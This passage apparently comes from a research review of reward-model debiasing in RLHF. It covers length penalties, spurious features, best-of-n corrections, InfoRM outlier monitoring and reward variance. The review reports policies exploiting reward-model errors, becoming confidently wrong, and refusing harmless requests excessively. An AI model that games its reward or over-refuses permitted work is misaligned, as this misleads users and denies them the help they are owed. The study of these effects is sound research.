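| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks right above wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

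Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The row below it shows the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; chance is 0.5.

With the stronger penalty, responses became shorter, as intended, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain them. MMLU accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who tested only MMLU would have missed the damage. Flattery, measured in the last row, showed no significant trend.

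Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution because confidence rose as accuracy fell. The evidence for harm is clearer than the evidence for substitution. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, with 0.15 from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. They also didn't test whether the reward model gave higher scores to more confident responses, so the rise in confidence could be a side effect of learning to write briefly. A useful control would be a policy that learned to write equally short responses without this reward model.

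The penalty is also fixed in advance, whereas the corrections in earlier sections estimate how much a reward model favors length and remove that amount. The reward model seems to have had little length bias to correct, since responses grew by only 12 tokens without the penalty. With λ = 4, length returned to about its starting value, and with four runs, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The significant damage appeared with λ = 8, when responses were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's.

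The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the accuracy estimate for λ = 8 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.52). Lamparth and colleagues cite some similar evidence from other models. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), policies trained with the same kind of length penalty still got worse late in training. The remaining problem was excessive caution and refusals, which the penalty doesn't address. That study described the refusals but didn't count them.

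### Nobody can list every feature

An evaluator has to choose which features to track, so a good result can show at most that no substitution occurred among those features. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) shows how hard it would be to complete the list. It audited the same Skywork reward model by rewriting responses without changing their length. For 10 of 17 candidate features, the reward model preferred the version with the feature, while a stronger language model preferred the one without it. The 10 included an invented quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to track.

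Deciding which features are spurious is also difficult. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it gives no further information about true quality once the prompt and the other features are known. Length often doesn't meet this definition because longer responses can contain more useful detail. If correcting another bias made responses longer, the change might therefore not count as substitution, even if most of the extra length were padding.

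### Two published corrections under best-of-n selection

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two corrections described earlier, length regression and the removal of a length direction, which other researchers had evaluated mainly on fixed data. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest, with and without correction.

The table shows how often the corrected model's choice beat the uncorrected model's on AlpacaEval, after adjusting for length, and how often the chosen answer to a grade-school math problem was correct.

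| Reward model | Win rate, direction removed (%) | Win rate, length regression (%) | Math, no correction (%) | Math, direction removed (%) | Math, length regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 46.2 | 48.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.5 | 50.1 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 51.7 | 48.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
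| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.8 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

Removing the direction improved the choices of four reward models on AlpacaEval. Length regression clearly helped one, slightly helped another and made two worse, even though it nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length across all prompts.

This happens because best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt. Within AlpacaEval prompts, AllenAI-Llama-8B already gave slightly higher scores to shorter responses, with a correlation of −0.06. Length regression adjusted for the pattern across prompts and moved this correlation to −0.10. On the math problems, the same method made all four newer reward models score longer answers too highly, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.15 instead of near zero.

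Most of these effects are small, and the adjusted win rate still depends somewhat on length. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure untargeted features here, so the losses could come from overcorrection rather than substitution. But the results show that a correction can pass a test on pooled data and still lead to worse choices.

### Debiased reward models that improved policies

Of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, 12 report better responses from the policy, and 5 show true quality falling in at least one setting. For two of those five, the evidence comes from the best-of-n tests above. The remaining 13 don't measure the correction's effect on a policy in isolation.

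The table gives some of the favorable results, based on the survey's summaries. The last column shows which features the researchers tracked in the policy's responses, apart from quality and the targeted bias.

| Reward model | Effect on the policy | Other features tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' length correction | Higher length-corrected win rates and shorter responses in all seven settings | None |
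| Bu and colleagues' adaptive method | GPT-4o preferred its responses 37% to 28%, with 228 tokens instead of 261 | None |
| *ODIN* | Higher scores than ordinary policies at the same response length | None |
| Crome, trained on edited answers | Length-corrected win rate of 59.9% instead of 52.4% | Length, refusals of harmless requests |
| *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* | Length-corrected win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher after DPO | None |

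Product of experts and the pairs built from other prompts also improved policies, as described earlier. These results cover several training methods and language models, while the evidence for harmful substitution comes mainly from one small policy. Debiasing a reward model therefore seems to improve the policies trained against it more often than it harms them.

But most of these studies use a language model as the judge, and such judges are biased towards confidence, flattery and certain formatting. If a correction made a policy more confidently wrong, its win rate could still rise. Crome's evaluation is one of the few that could detect a side effect. It found a small increase in refusals of harmless requests under best-of-n selection, 0.1 to 0.7 points above the rate with an ordinary reward model.

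The results don't always replicate. When Bu and colleagues tested *ODIN* on other data, its policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%, as judged by GPT-4o. In the same tests, length balancing led to a policy that won 25% and lost 45%. Its responses shrank from 198 tokens before training to 125.

InfoRM offers a way to monitor policies without listing features. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model to keep only the information in a response that helps predict the preference label. In the resulting representation, responses that exploited the reward model's errors lay far from the starting model's responses, as measured by Mahalanobis distance (the distance from the center of a group of points relative to the group's spread in each direction).

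The share of a policy's responses that are outliers by this measure serves as a warning, and penalizing the distance during training can discourage such responses. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained with InfoRM consistently did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and the penalty improved them further.

The monitoring tracks the policy's own responses, which fixed benchmarks can't do. But Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which responses were exploiting the reward model, so their evidence covers only errors that GPT-4 recognizes. A preference in the labels, such as one for confident language, would also count as useful information and stay in the representation.

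### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs predicts only roughly how good the resulting policy will be. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Their accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy quality of 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a reward model that scored 73.6 on RewardBench trained a better policy than one that scored 79.8, though the policies' average scores differed by only about a point and each came from a single run.

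Part of the explanation is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is how much the rewards differ among responses the policy is likely to give to the same prompt. If four responses get rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the reward model may rank them perfectly, but the policy gets almost no signal about which to make more likely.

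They prove that when the variance $V$ under the starting policy is low, training must be slow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to increasing the true reward as well as the reward model's own. For a simplified kind of policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve true quality than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model can succeed by giving a very high reward to one good response, even if it ranks nearly all the others wrongly.

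Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained several reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows some of these reward models, after rescaling to make their variances comparable.

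| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

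Policies trained against the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved in true quality much more slowly than those trained against less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation with accuracy depends on the choice of reward models, since Razin and colleagues deliberately included one that was perfectly accurate but had low variance.

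High variance doesn't make up for low accuracy. In another experiment, several policies were trained with four public reward models. The model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't improve to match. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy. With longer training, gains from the learned reward models leveled off sooner than gains from the true reward, and true quality sometimes fell. Accuracy matters more for best-of-n selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

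These findings make it harder to compare debiased and ordinary reward models. In the example with length and confidence, removing the length weight reduces the reward variance from 0.75 to 0.25, which raises the minimum training time by 44%. If a developer trained a policy against each model for the same number of steps, the debiased policy might show less length growth and fewer exploited errors only because it had changed less. Comparing the policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, as well as after the same number of steps, would help separate the effect of slower training from that of a better reward.
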